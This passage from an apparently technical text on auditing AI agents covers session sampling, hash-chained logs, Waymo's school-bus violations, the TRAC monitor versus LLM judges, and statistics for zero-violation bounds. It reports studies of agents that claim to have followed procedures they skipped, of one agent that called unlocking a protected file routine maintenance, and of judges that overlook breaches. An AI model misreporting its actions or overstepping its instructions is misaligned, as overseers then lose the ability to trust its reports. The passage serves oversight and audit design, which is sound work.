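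Who selects the sessions also matters. A company that hands over "a representative sample" has chosen what the auditor will see, and even an honest choice can mislead. About 31% of the sessions in their pool came from a single software project, so Lim and Neo drew from each project in turn and took no more than four from any one. This made the sample more varied, but it no longer reflected how often each kind of session occurs. An auditor estimating a violation rate needs a random sample and should draw it personally. The company supplies a list of session numbers, the auditor picks from it, and the company has to produce exactly those sessions.

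The list of sessions might be incomplete. If sessions are numbered consecutively, deleting one leaves a gap, unless the company renumbers the rest. A check against records that someone else holds is harder for the company to defeat. For example, if the bank's statement shows 412 large transfers and the log shows 409, three are missing from the log.

An auditor can also run test accounts and then look for those sessions in the log. If a company has deleted 10% of its sessions at random, the chance that all 20 test sessions survive is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so the auditor has about an 88% chance of noticing. A dishonest company would be more likely to delete only the sessions that contain violations, and the auditor would then notice only if some of the test sessions contained violations.

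To make edits to a log detectable, a program can compute a hash, or short fingerprint, for each entry from its text and the previous entry's fingerprint. Changing an old entry then changes its fingerprint and every later one. The company could still recompute the whole chain, so it has to deposit the latest fingerprint with an outsider at regular intervals. Each deposit makes any later change to the entries it covers detectable. This method can't detect events that the company never logged, or logged falsely from the start.

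### Field observation: Waymo and Austin's school buses

Some systems act in public, where anyone with a camera can record them. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. In 2025, Austin's school district found that Waymo's driverless taxis were breaking this rule.

The rule has the same form as the payment rule. Let *pass* be true when the car passes the bus, and *off* when the bus has switched off its red lights and folded in its stop arm. For each encounter with a bus that is showing its signals, the car must satisfy

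(¬*pass* U *off*) ∨ □¬*pass*.

A photograph of a car waiting for a school bus doesn't prove that the car complied with the law, because it might drive off a second later with the bus's stop arm still out. Many of Waymo's violations happened this way.

In 2024 Austin ISD put cameras on all 519 of its school buses to catch drivers who pass illegally, according to School Transportation News. Its bus drivers had not reported any problem with Waymo. Officials discovered the violations when they reviewed the video, assistant police chief Travis Pickford explains in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. By 20 November 2025 they had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. The district's letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), describes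 a Waymo car that passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

The Austin district did not need Waymo's training data, source code or cooperation to establish this. It had a clear rule, a timed video of each encounter and a way to identify the car. Waymo disputed the significance of the violations more than whether they had occurred. Pickford told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the company paid each ticket on time, but at first rejected the district's view that its cars endangered students, and refused to stop operating during school pick-up and drop-off hours.

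By then, the federal road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), had started its own inquiry with a preliminary evaluation opened on 17 October 2025. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason. The reports were about an incident in Atlanta, where the public schools later recorded six violations.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covers its December 2025 recall of the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo's cars are designed to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus and drove on. Cameras on the buses could not have revealed this cause. Waymo linked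 12 citations to the fault, fewer than the district's 19 violations, because it counted only tickets resulting from the fault, while the district counted breaches of the law.

Waymo installed a correction in all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. When it announced the recall, it said it believed its software fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district had already objected that five violations came after Waymo assured it in a letter of 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence that the correction failed, since some of the cars may still have been running the old software. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* put the total at 24 and listed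 violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, when every car had the new version.

The January violation had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, the car stopped and prompted a remote human assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The bus video would show the same breach as before. Although the software correctly stopped the car and requested the right information, Waymo's system as a whole broke the rule.

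In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its evaluation with a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles. Those vehicles are nearly three quarters of the ones Waymo owns, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (2026). Claims Journal also reports that most of the known incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the correction. The query is not yet a finding, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes, and Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March.

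The correction didn't end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. Most incidents could fall after 17 November just because that period was much longer. In Austin, the count rose by five between 20 November and 12 January, or about 0.7 a week, compared with 1.5 a week before. Those weeks include the winter holiday, when few school buses run, so the real improvement was probably smaller. Five events are also too few to measure it well.

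Pickford compared the cars with human drivers, about 98% of whom did not receive a second ticket that semester, and told The Texas Tribune that "the Waymos were not learning". The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because one person meets few stopped buses while a whole fleet of cars shares the same software. A fairer measure would be the share of encounters in which a Waymo car passed illegally. The district couldn't calculate this from its tickets, which don't record the cars that waited properly, but Waymo's logs could supply the number of encounters. The district also couldn't be sure that its tickets covered every violation, since Waymo's own monitoring found the first violation the company knows of, on 22 September, which never led to a citation.

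## Deciding whether a recorded trajectory broke the rule

An auditor who has a formula and a set of trajectories must still decide whether each trajectory broke the rule. The auditor can give a language model, known as an LLM judge, the whole trajectory and the rule in plain English, and ask whether the rule was broken. Alternatively, a labeller can mark which events happened at each step, and a monitor can then apply the formula to those marks.

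A language model judge is quicker to set up because nobody has to write a formula, and it can handle rules about tone that are hard to formalise. But it has to find the events and work out their order in a single pass, and it may give a different verdict on a second run. The split approach uses the language model only for small questions, such as "does this message approve invoice k?" A program then checks the order of events, and it always gives the same verdict on the same labels.

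### How TRAC reaches a verdict

Alamdari and colleagues built a version of the split approach called TRAC (Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance). It goes through a trajectory one step at a time:

1. The labeller reads the record so far and lists the propositions that are true at this step.
2. The program rewrites the formula into a new one, which describes what the rest of the trajectory must do for the rule to hold. This rewriting is called progression.
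3. If the new formula is simply "False", the verdict is "violated". If it is "True", the verdict is "satisfied". Anything else is "undecided".
4. If the formula changed, the program saves the step number, input, output, labels and new formula. These saved entries form the witness, which is the evidence for the verdict.

Progression replaces each proposition with True or False, according to the labels. The two temporal operators in the payment rule need rules of their own. Writing prg(φ) for the rewritten form of φ, these are

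prg(□φ) = prg(φ) ∧ □φ

prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ)).

Each one splits a requirement into what must be true now and what carries over to the next step.

Here is how TRAC would process a five-step trajectory under the payment rule for one invoice, (¬*pay* U *ok*) ∨ □¬*pay*.

| Step | Input and output | True propositions | Formula afterwards | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user submits a $14,000 invoice; the agent asks the manager for approval | None | Unchanged | Undecided |
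| 2 | The approval tool returns "pending"; the agent tells the user | None | Unchanged | Undecided |
| 3 | The manager writes "looks fine, go ahead once legal has seen it"; the agent thanks her | None | Unchanged | Undecided |
| 4 | No new input; the agent transfers $14,000 | *pay* | False | Violated |
| 5 | The manager writes "legal is happy, approved"; the agent files the receipt | *ok* | False | Violated |

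At each of the first three steps, *ok* is false and ¬*pay* is true, so the "until" part becomes False ∨ (True ∧ (¬*pay* U *ok*)), which is the formula it started as. At step 4 both parts fail:

prg(¬*pay* U *ok*) = False ∨ (False ∧ (¬*pay* U *ok*)) = False

prg(□¬*pay*) = False ∧ □¬*pay* = False.

The approval at step 5 comes too late, because False stays False however the program rewrites it.

The witness has a single entry, for step 4, because the formula changed only there. That entry identifies the transfer, but the transfer is a breach only because no approval came before it. Confirming the verdict therefore still requires reading steps 1 to 3.

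The basic version of TRAC finds only the first violation of a formula. A second version restarts with the original formula after each verdict, so it can count repeated violations. In the example, it would output "violated" at step 4 and "satisfied" at step 5, because the late approval satisfies the restarted formula. An auditor using this version should therefore count the violations rather than rely on the last verdict.

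### What the soundness theorem guarantees

Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound, meaning that any verdict of "violated" or "satisfied" is correct and permanent. They assume that the labeller never marks a false proposition as true or misses a true one.

The guarantee doesn't cover "undecided". TRAC can return this verdict when the outcome is already settled, because progression doesn't always detect that a formula cannot be satisfied. For instance, the contradictory rule ◇*pay* ∧ □¬*pay* stays undecided as long as the agent makes no payment, although no trajectory could satisfy it. Such cases are rare in real specifications, according to earlier work that Alamdari and colleagues cite.

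The perfect-labeller assumption is much harder to meet. If the labeller treats the manager's message at step 3 as an approval, the formula becomes True at that step and the verdict is "satisfied", regardless of the transfer at step 4. The program evaluates the formula correctly whether or not the message is labelled an approval, so the verdict depends entirely on how the labeller reads that message.

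### Testing TRAC against LLM judges

Alamdari and colleagues compared the two approaches in three simulated environments. In the first, agents delivered 20 packages by truck under 27 rules, many about delivery order. In the second, agents cooked a meal under four rules, one of which allowed them to pick up the knife only if they would cut something within four steps. In the third, agents did a measurement task under five rules, one of which required them to take a substance's temperature before putting it in a box. That rule has the same form as one requiring approval before a payment.

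Each auditing method had to find every violation in the agents' logs. Some language-model judges received only the log and the rules, while others also received one to three examples of compliance and violation for each rule. A third group received those examples and a perfect list of the propositions true at each step. TRAC used the same language models, but only as labellers.

The researchers scored each method over 40 runs using F1, a measure that combines precision (the share of reported findings that are correct) with recall (the share of true findings that the method reports):

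F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If a log contains 10 violations and an auditor reports 12, of which 8 are real, precision is 0.67, recall is 0.8 and F1 is 0.73. Reporting everything would give perfect recall but poor precision, so F1 wouldn't be high unless violations were very common.

TRAC with a small model as labeller matched or beat the largest models working as judges. Giving the judges perfect labels meant they no longer had to recognise events, but it did not reliably improve their scores, so much of their trouble must have come from reasoning about the order of events.

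The design favours TRAC somewhat. The answers counted as correct were TRAC's own output when given perfect labels, so a judge that reasonably read an English rule differently from its formula lost marks. The judges also had to check every action against every rule in a single response, which is hard with 27 rules. The judge models, which included GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all date from 2025 or earlier. A stronger model might do better, especially if it could write and run its own checking program, though it would then be using something close to the split approach.

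### Distance, number of rules and complexity

Alamdari and colleagues generated artificial records in which labelling was trivial, to isolate reasoning about order. A typical step was "Observed a red oval (number 19) alongside a deer". The judge had to decide whether a record satisfied a rule. Half of the records did, so guessing would score about 50%. The simple rule was ◇(A ∧ ○◇B), meaning that A happens at some point and B happens later. The complex rule was a tree of alternatives with 16 possible paths, each requiring a series of events in order.

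The first test varied the gap between relevant events from 1 step to 1,000. On the simple rule, smaller models became less accurate at a gap of about 10 and eventually did almost no better than guessing, while frontier models, the most capable ones tested, stayed accurate. On the complex rule, frontier models also got worse as the gap grew. The second test varied the number of rules from 1 to 20 and had a similar result. Smaller models got worse even when the rules were simple, and frontier models did once the rules were complex. Adding irrelevant detail to each step had the same effect. Wording the rule more precisely or adding its formula didn't reliably help.

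Two features of the design make the causes hard to separate. Records became longer as the gap grew, so length could explain some of the decline. In the complex version of the second test, the average gap also rose from about 23 steps with one rule to 117 with five, then fell to 40 with twenty. The drop between one rule and five may therefore be due as much to the longer gap as to the number of rules.

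The payment rule is closer to the simple formula than to the tree, which suggests that a frontier model could follow its order of events even in a long log. But judges can also fail on rules that need no reasoning about order. In *Claw-Eval*, Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026) wrote 125 rules forbidding particular actions in simulated office work and used a program to check the agents' tool calls against them. They then gave Gemini 3 Flash the full transcripts and the program's source code. It missed 12 of the 27 violations that the program had caught, and sometimes justified the agent's actions. When it was also given the servers' logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. With only 27 violations, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about a quarter to nearly two thirds.

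Judges do better on short, orderly records. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a refund desk and made 400 trajectories, 300 of which contained one deliberate fault, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. A fairly small model, told to check each step, caught all 200 faults of the four types that left the agent's final reply unchanged, and raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. Faults that arose naturally were harder to catch. When a model ran the refund desk, the step-checking judge flagged only 6 of the 13 runs that a rule-based program had marked as faulty.

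That program caught every fault of four types but none of the other two, because its eight rules didn't cover them. A monitor can find only breaches that someone has defined. An auditor can therefore use a monitor to check the stated constraint and a judge to look for conduct that nobody anticipated, then add a rule to the monitor for any useful discovery.

### What an agent says and what it did

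An agent may tell the user that it followed a procedure when it didn't. Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, measured how often this happens by comparing a model's statements with its tool calls. In the main experiment, six models had to check 50 files by opening each individually, although they also had a tool that could process the files in a batch. Shin ran each model ten times under each of four wordings of the request. The table shows the average percentage of files opened individually under two of these wordings.

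| Model | Plain request | Explicit ban on batch reading |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 10 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 | 90 |

Under the plain request, the models agreed to the procedure in at least 90% of the 60 sessions but followed it in none. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed all ten times and used the batch tool every time.

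The zeros depend heavily on how the request was worded. Shin summarises the plain request as "check these files", and if the request contained little more than that, using a batch tool was hardly disobedient. But a model that promised to open each file and then didn't still made a false statement. GPT-4o and Llama also mostly ignored even an explicit ban.

Compliance also varied widely between tasks. Models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of sessions that required it, but masked personal information before analysing a file in only 4%. The masking task offered no batch tool, so a convenient shortcut can't be the whole explanation. An auditor shouldn't assume that an agent which follows one procedure will follow another. These models are from 2024 and 2025, but the problem persists in Lim and Neo's November 2026 audits, where GPT-5.6 Terra described unlocking a protected file as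 routine maintenance.

Shin also tested whether people could detect the difference from text alone. Nine volunteers classified 29 matched pairs of sessions without seeing any tool calls. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.13, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority vote correctly identified none of the 15 compliant sessions. Guessing would usually have produced at least one correct answer, so the volunteers may have leaned towards suspicion. Six language models given the same text scored 40% to 53% on average, against 33% for guessing among the three categories. Automatic scoring of the tool-call logs was at least 95% accurate.

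Shin supports this result with a theorem. Let Y be the text an observer sees and B the system's behaviour. The part of the behaviour that the text doesn't predict is

D = B − E[B | Y],

where E[B | Y] is the best prediction of B from Y. The theorem states that any judgement f(Y) based only on the text carries no information about D:

I(D; f(Y)) = 0.

It relies on the data processing inequality, a standard result that processing a message can't add information about its source. Shin concludes that no human or model, "present or future", could detect the gap from text alone.

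This conclusion is too strong, because the proof assumes that D is independent of Y. For a yes/no question such as "did the agent get approval?", that is true only if the text reveals either nothing about the answer or the whole answer. The theorem therefore assumes most of its conclusion. Real text often gives partial clues, and the language models' scores suggest that Shin's sessions contained some.

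If a compliant run and a non-compliant run end with the same reply, an auditor cannot tell from the reply which one broke the rule. Mohammadi's experiment included 200 such cases. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, but it flagged the matching clean runs exactly as often, so its flags did not distinguish faulty runs from clean ones. Anyone testing a judge should therefore include a clean version of each faulty trajectory and subtract the judge's flag rate on the clean versions from its rate on the faulty ones.

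For the payment rule, the labeller should mark *ok* only on the basis of the manager's own message or the approval tool's result. The agent's statement that "the manager has approved this" is one of the claims being audited. Tool calls are also limited evidence, because a transfer may fail and an agent may open a file without reading it. Shin planted errors in the files to check that models had read them, and Ye and colleagues kept the servers' logs and a snapshot of the final state alongside the transcript. In a payment audit, the bank statement shows whether the transfer went through.

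### Labelling errors and disputed labels

Alamdari and colleagues measured how accurately six language models labelled individual propositions. Accuracy was 98% or 99% in the measurement task and 87% to 99% in the cooking task, but only 77% to 79% in the truck task, where the largest models did no better than the smallest. A likely reason is that some truck propositions, such as whether a storage area is free, depend on everything loaded earlier, while the labelling prompt centred on the current action. If so, a program that tracks the truck's contents would help more than a bigger model.

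Even 99% accuracy per step can be too low for a long record. Suppose the labeller wrongly marks *ok* at 1% of steps, and 40 steps come before an unapproved transfer. If the errors are independent, there is a 33% chance that at least one false approval hides the breach. The auditor can reduce this risk by using a script to find the transfers and using the language model only to label messages from people who are allowed to approve them. The model might then label two steps instead of 40.

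Missed approvals cause the opposite problem. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 large invoices and skips approval on 10 of them. If the labeller overlooks 5% of the genuine approvals, it will report about 50 false violations, five times the number of real ones. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these two errors. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) points out that earlier benchmarks typically reported only one overall figure for a judge's reliability, based on a small sample.

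Researchers usually check automatic labels against human ones. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), which studies coding agents that overstep their instructions, had three annotators label each of 200 cases and used the majority label. Language models' labels closely matched the human ones on narrow questions, such as whether an agent had read the required files. The models had difficulty judging whether an agent had followed its instructions overall, because this required tracking every action through a long log.

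A majority vote on a label hides disagreement between reviewers. If two reviewers say that "go ahead once legal has seen it" is an approval and one says it isn't, the vote records only *ok*. The auditor can instead run the monitor under both labels. If the verdict is the same, the dispute doesn't matter. If the verdict changes, as it would in the five-step example, the auditor should report the case as disputed and ask the company whether its policy recognises conditional approvals. If it does, the auditor also needs a new proposition for the legal review.

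Asking the same model several times is a poor substitute for a second reviewer. Mohammadi took a majority vote over three answers from one judge model, which tripled the cost without a measurable gain in accuracy. The vote missed 42 of 50 replies containing an invented promise, and in 32 of those cases none of the three answers flagged the promise.

Human reviewers should see the tool calls, as Shin recommends, but not the automatic verdict, which could sway them. They should check a random sample of the trajectories marked *ok* as well as the flagged ones. Reviewers who check only flagged trajectories will remove false alarms but miss every breach that was wrongly marked *ok*. The random sample gives them a chance to find some of these breaches, and it also supplies the error rates that an auditor needs to correct an estimated violation rate.

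## How many clean trials support a claim of compliance

Suppose an auditor draws 3,000 of the payment agent's sessions at random and finds no violations. The true violation rate may still be above zero, and the auditor can calculate how high it could plausibly be.

### The zero-violation bound

Let p be the true violation rate, and assume that the sessions are independent, so that knowing how one turned out doesn't help to predict another. Each session is clean with probability 1 − p, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

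(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a given side effect. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this shortcut to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero. Drug regulators also call for the shortcut when a side effect never appeared in a trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

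The usual formula for an error bar fails when no violations are observed. It uses the standard error √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed violation rate. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that this is zero whenever p̂ is zero. Ten clean sessions would therefore seem to prove perfect compliance.

For 3,000 clean sessions, the correct upper limit on the breach rate is 0.1%, so a product with a million sessions a day could still have up to 1,000 breaches daily.

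| Violation rate to rule out | Clean sessions needed | Breaches a day at that rate, with a million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 100 |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 1 |

Three million sessions may be feasible for a short simulated task. Testing the chatbot's three-hour reminder takes three and a half hours per session, so three million sessions would require about 1,200 years of conversation in total, even if split across many accounts.

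The 95% confidence level means that if the true violation rate were 0.1% or more, a clean run of 3,000 trials would happen at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below 0.1%, because that probability also depends on what the auditor believed before the trials. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals, which include such a belief in the calculation. If the auditor starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the upper limit after n clean trials is 1 − 0.05^(1/(n+1)), which is still about 0.1% for 3,000 trials.

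The same arithmetic gives the chance that an audit will detect a problem. If the true violation rate is 0.1%, the chance of seeing at least one violation in 1,000 trials is 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰), so more than a third of such audits would record none. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies this calculation to public safety tests. A model that gave harmful answers to 0.1% of prompts would have a 59% chance of a perfect score on AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests.

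### When a violation turns up

If the rule tolerates a small violation rate, one violation doesn't prove non-compliance, but the auditor then needs more sessions to show compliance. Showing a rate below 0.1% with 95% confidence takes about 4,740 sessions if one contains a violation, 6,290 if two do and 10,510 if five do. These figures come from the Clopper–Pearson method, which extends the zero-violation formula to any number of violations.

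*CORE-RL* (2026), which applies the method to simulated robots, suggests adding trials only while certification still looks possible. This saves effort but weakens the guarantee, because the Clopper–Pearson limit assumes that the auditor fixed the number of trials in advance. Suppose an auditor plans 2,995 sessions and extends the audit to 4,740 whenever exactly one violation appears. The second chance to pass raises the probability that an agent with a true violation rate of 0.1% passes from 5% to about 7.6%. An auditor who wants to decide during the audit when to stop needs an e-process, a running measure of evidence that remains valid whenever the auditor stops.

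### Sessions that resemble each other

Sessions from the same account often share settings, history and a user's habits. If one customer's configuration causes the agent to skip approval, it may do so in many of that customer's sessions and in no one else's. Thirty clean sessions from one account are therefore weaker evidence than one clean session from each of thirty accounts.

Within-account correlation, written ρ, measures this resemblance. It is 0 if two sessions from one account are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all of an account's sessions turn out the same way. With m sessions per account, n sessions are worth roughly

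n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For 100 accounts with 30 sessions each and a correlation of 0.1, this gives 3,000/3.9, or about 770. The table shows the effect of other values on the same 3,000 clean sessions.

| Within-account correlation | Equivalent independent sessions | 95% upper limit on the violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 0.1 | 770 | 0.39% |
| 0.31 | 300 | 1.0% |
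| 0.74 | 133 | 2.2% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Kaur warns that substituting this reduced number into the zero-violation formula gives only an approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each account has its own violation rate. With a correlation of 0.1, that model gives an upper limit of about 0.22%, which is lower than 0.39% but still more than twice the limit for independent sessions.

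An auditor who has seen no violations also can't estimate the correlation, because identical results don't show whether violations cluster, so the value has to come from other data. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for voice agents, found correlations between repeated trials of the same scenario ranging from near zero to 0.31, depending on the measure and the model. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (Zhou, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found much higher values, from 0.59 to 0.95 with a median of 0.74, when models attempted the same programming problem five times. Both projects measured repeated tasks, mostly scored for success, so neither establishes the correlation for violations within an account, but they suggest that assuming 0.1 is optimistic.

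The best remedy is to use more accounts with fewer sessions in each. If opening accounts is expensive, a formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the most efficient number of sessions per account:

√( (1 − ρ)/ρ × cost of an account / cost of a session ).

If outcomes from sessions on the same account have a correlation of 0.1 and an account costs four times as much as a session, the most efficient number of sessions per account is six. Running thirty would spend much of the budget on sessions that add little new information.

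### Correcting for an imperfect judge

So far, the calculations have assumed that every verdict is right. Suppose instead that a language-model judge flags 2% of sessions, and that checks against human labels show it catches 90% of breaches (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of clean sessions (its specificity). Flags come from both real breaches and false alarms, so if the true rate is θ,

0.02 = 0.90θ + 0.01(1 − θ).

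Solving for θ gives

θ = (0.02 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.01/0.89,

or about 1.1%. In 10,000 sessions, the judge would flag 200, of which about 101 would be real breaches and 99 false alarms. It would also miss about 11 breaches.

This correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes uncertainty about the judge's accuracy. If the auditor measured that accuracy on 100 known breaches and 1,000 known clean sessions, the interval for the true violation rate would run from about 0.3% to 1.8%, even with 10,000 audited sessions. Over four fifths of the variance comes from the estimate of how often the judge clears clean sessions. If the judge cleared 98% of them instead of 99%, false alarms alone would account for every flag, and the estimated violation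 rate would be zero. Having people check more clean sessions would therefore narrow the interval far more than auditing another 10,000 sessions.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 is only slightly above zero, because the formula divides by that number. The correction can also go wrong when an auditor measures a judge's accuracy on one model and applies the result to another. On biology questions, the number was 0.38 when a judge graded one model and 0.09 when the same judge graded a second. An auditor should therefore calibrate the judge on sessions from the product under audit.

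Repeating the judge's verdict adds little, as with Mohammadi's majority votes. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten verdicts from one model on the same item provided only as much information as between one and two independent verdicts.

The zero-violation limit also needs correcting when a judge flags nothing, because the judge may have missed breaches. If the judge never raises false alarms, the auditor divides the limit by the judge's sensitivity, the share of breaches it catches. For 3,000 sessions, a sensitivity of 90% raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.11%. Gemini 3 Flash caught only 15 of 27 violations in the test by Ye and colleagues, and that sensitivity would raise the limit to 0.18%.

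### Who has to prove what

Cen and Alur propose treating an audit as a hypothesis test, which means someone must choose the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Suppose a regulator tolerates a violation rate of up to 0.1%. It can presume that the agent complies and require the auditor to show otherwise, or presume that the agent doesn't comply and require the company to show that it does. With 3,000 independent sessions and at most a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting the presumption, the auditor would need to find at least seven violations to show non-compliance, while the company could show compliance only if there were no violations.

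| Violations found | If the law presumes compliance | If the law presumes non-compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No finding against the company | The company has shown compliance |
| 1 to 6 | No finding against the company | The company has not shown compliance |
| 7 or more | The auditor has shown non-compliance | The company has not shown compliance |

If there are one to six violations, the evidence establishes neither compliance nor non-compliance, so the result depends on which one the audit presumes. Both tests are also weak with this number of trials. An agent that violates the constraint at half the permitted rate would fail to show compliance 78% of the time, and one that violates it at twice the permitted rate would avoid a finding of non-compliance 61% of the time.

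More sessions help whichever side has to prove its case. With 30,000 sessions, a company could record as many as 20 violations and still show compliance, and an agent that committed violations at half the permitted rate would pass about 92% of the time. Cen and Alur conclude that the legal presumption affects how much evidence a company will volunteer, because a company benefits from releasing as little data as possible if the law presumes compliance but has a reason to open its logs if the law presumes non-compliance.

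Radiation safety offers a precedent. In US surveys, inspectors can presume that an item is too radioactive to release until measurements show otherwise. Alternatively, they can presume that a site meets the release criteria, an option described in a review by the Environmental Protection Agency's science advisers (EPA, 2025). Taking too few measurements makes inspectors more likely to hold back safe items under the first presumption and more likely to release contaminated ones under the second (EPA, 2015).

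Unclear drafting can make a legal test incoherent. Cen and Alur write that New York City's Local Law 144, which requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, calls for statistical significance without specifying a null hypothesis. A significant result can only be evidence against the null hypothesis, so if the law's null hypothesis is that a tool is fair, no amount of data could confirm its fairness with statistical significance.

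*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) notes that a common argument for putting the burden on companies is that they know more about their models than regulators do. The argument is strong when the company holds the logs and can run tests cheaply. But a small company with a compliant product may be unable to afford 30,000 sessions, and no company can prove that its agent will never skip approval. A presumption of non-compliance is therefore workable only if the regulator also states a tolerable rate of violations, which is a policy choice that can't be determined by statistics.

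The 5% error risk is also a choice. Kaur instead bases the required number of clean trials on how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a regulator thinks an unacceptable violation rate of 0.1% and an acceptable rate of 0.05% are equally likely, and considers a wrongful approval 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. The regulator should ask for 9,204 clean trials, about three times as many as the 95% limit requires.

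### What the sample covers

Every figure above applies only to the conditions the auditor sampled. Suppose that in 1% of real sessions someone tells the payment agent that the chief executive has already approved the invoice, and the agent always accepts this as approval. The true violation rate is 1%. An auditor whose scripts never include this message could run three million sessions without finding the problem. A random sample of 3,000 real sessions would contain about 30 of these cases.

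Kaur states formally that, without an assumption linking test conditions to real ones, a clean test places no limit on the violation rate in use. Kaur also compared two public safety benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries. Benchmark prompts had a textual similarity score of 0.18 with each other but only 0.057 with the real queries. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since the benchmarks imitate attackers and the queries came from ordinary users, but it rules out treating a benchmark score as the violation rate in everyday use.

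Even a random sample can mislead if the rule seldom applies. If only 60 of the 3,000 sessions involve an invoice above $10,000, the upper limit on the violation rate is still 0.1% per session, but it is 4.9% per large invoice. An auditor should report both, because the higher limit applies to a customer who mainly pays large invoices.

Clean trials also give less assurance when users can keep trying. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) studied dangerous tasks that an agent must complete in stages. They considered an agent that had failed all ten test attempts at each of four stages. If every failure in real use sent it back to the start, it could make at least 169 attempts before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%. If it kept its progress, it could make only 10. A fraudster who can resume a half-successful conversation with the payment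 agent is closer to the second case. Both figures assume that success is no more likely in real use than in the test, which the test itself doesn't check.

### Testing many rules at once

An audit may cover twenty rules. If the law presumes compliance and the auditor tests each rule with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a product that only just meets every limit has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. If companies must instead prove compliance and each test has a 5% risk of a false pass, a product that only just exceeds every limit has the same chance of at least one false pass.

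The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted risk by the number of rules, and it works even if the tests are related. With twenty rules and a total permitted risk of 5%, each rule gets 0.25%. This only doubles the number of clean sessions needed to show a rate below 0.1% on every rule, from about 3,000 to about 6,000, provided that each session gives the agent an opportunity to break all twenty.

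The correction works only if the auditor counts every test. Cen and Alur warn that the problem gets worse when nobody knows in advance how many audits there will be, or when earlier results determine which audits follow. A company can exploit this by repeating a test privately and publishing only a clean result. If its agent breaks the rule in 0.1% of sessions, a batch of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of being clean, and five batches have a 90% chance of including at least one clean batch. Kaur therefore recommends registering the sampling plan and the pass criteria publicly before testing starts.

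## Searching for violations that random trials miss

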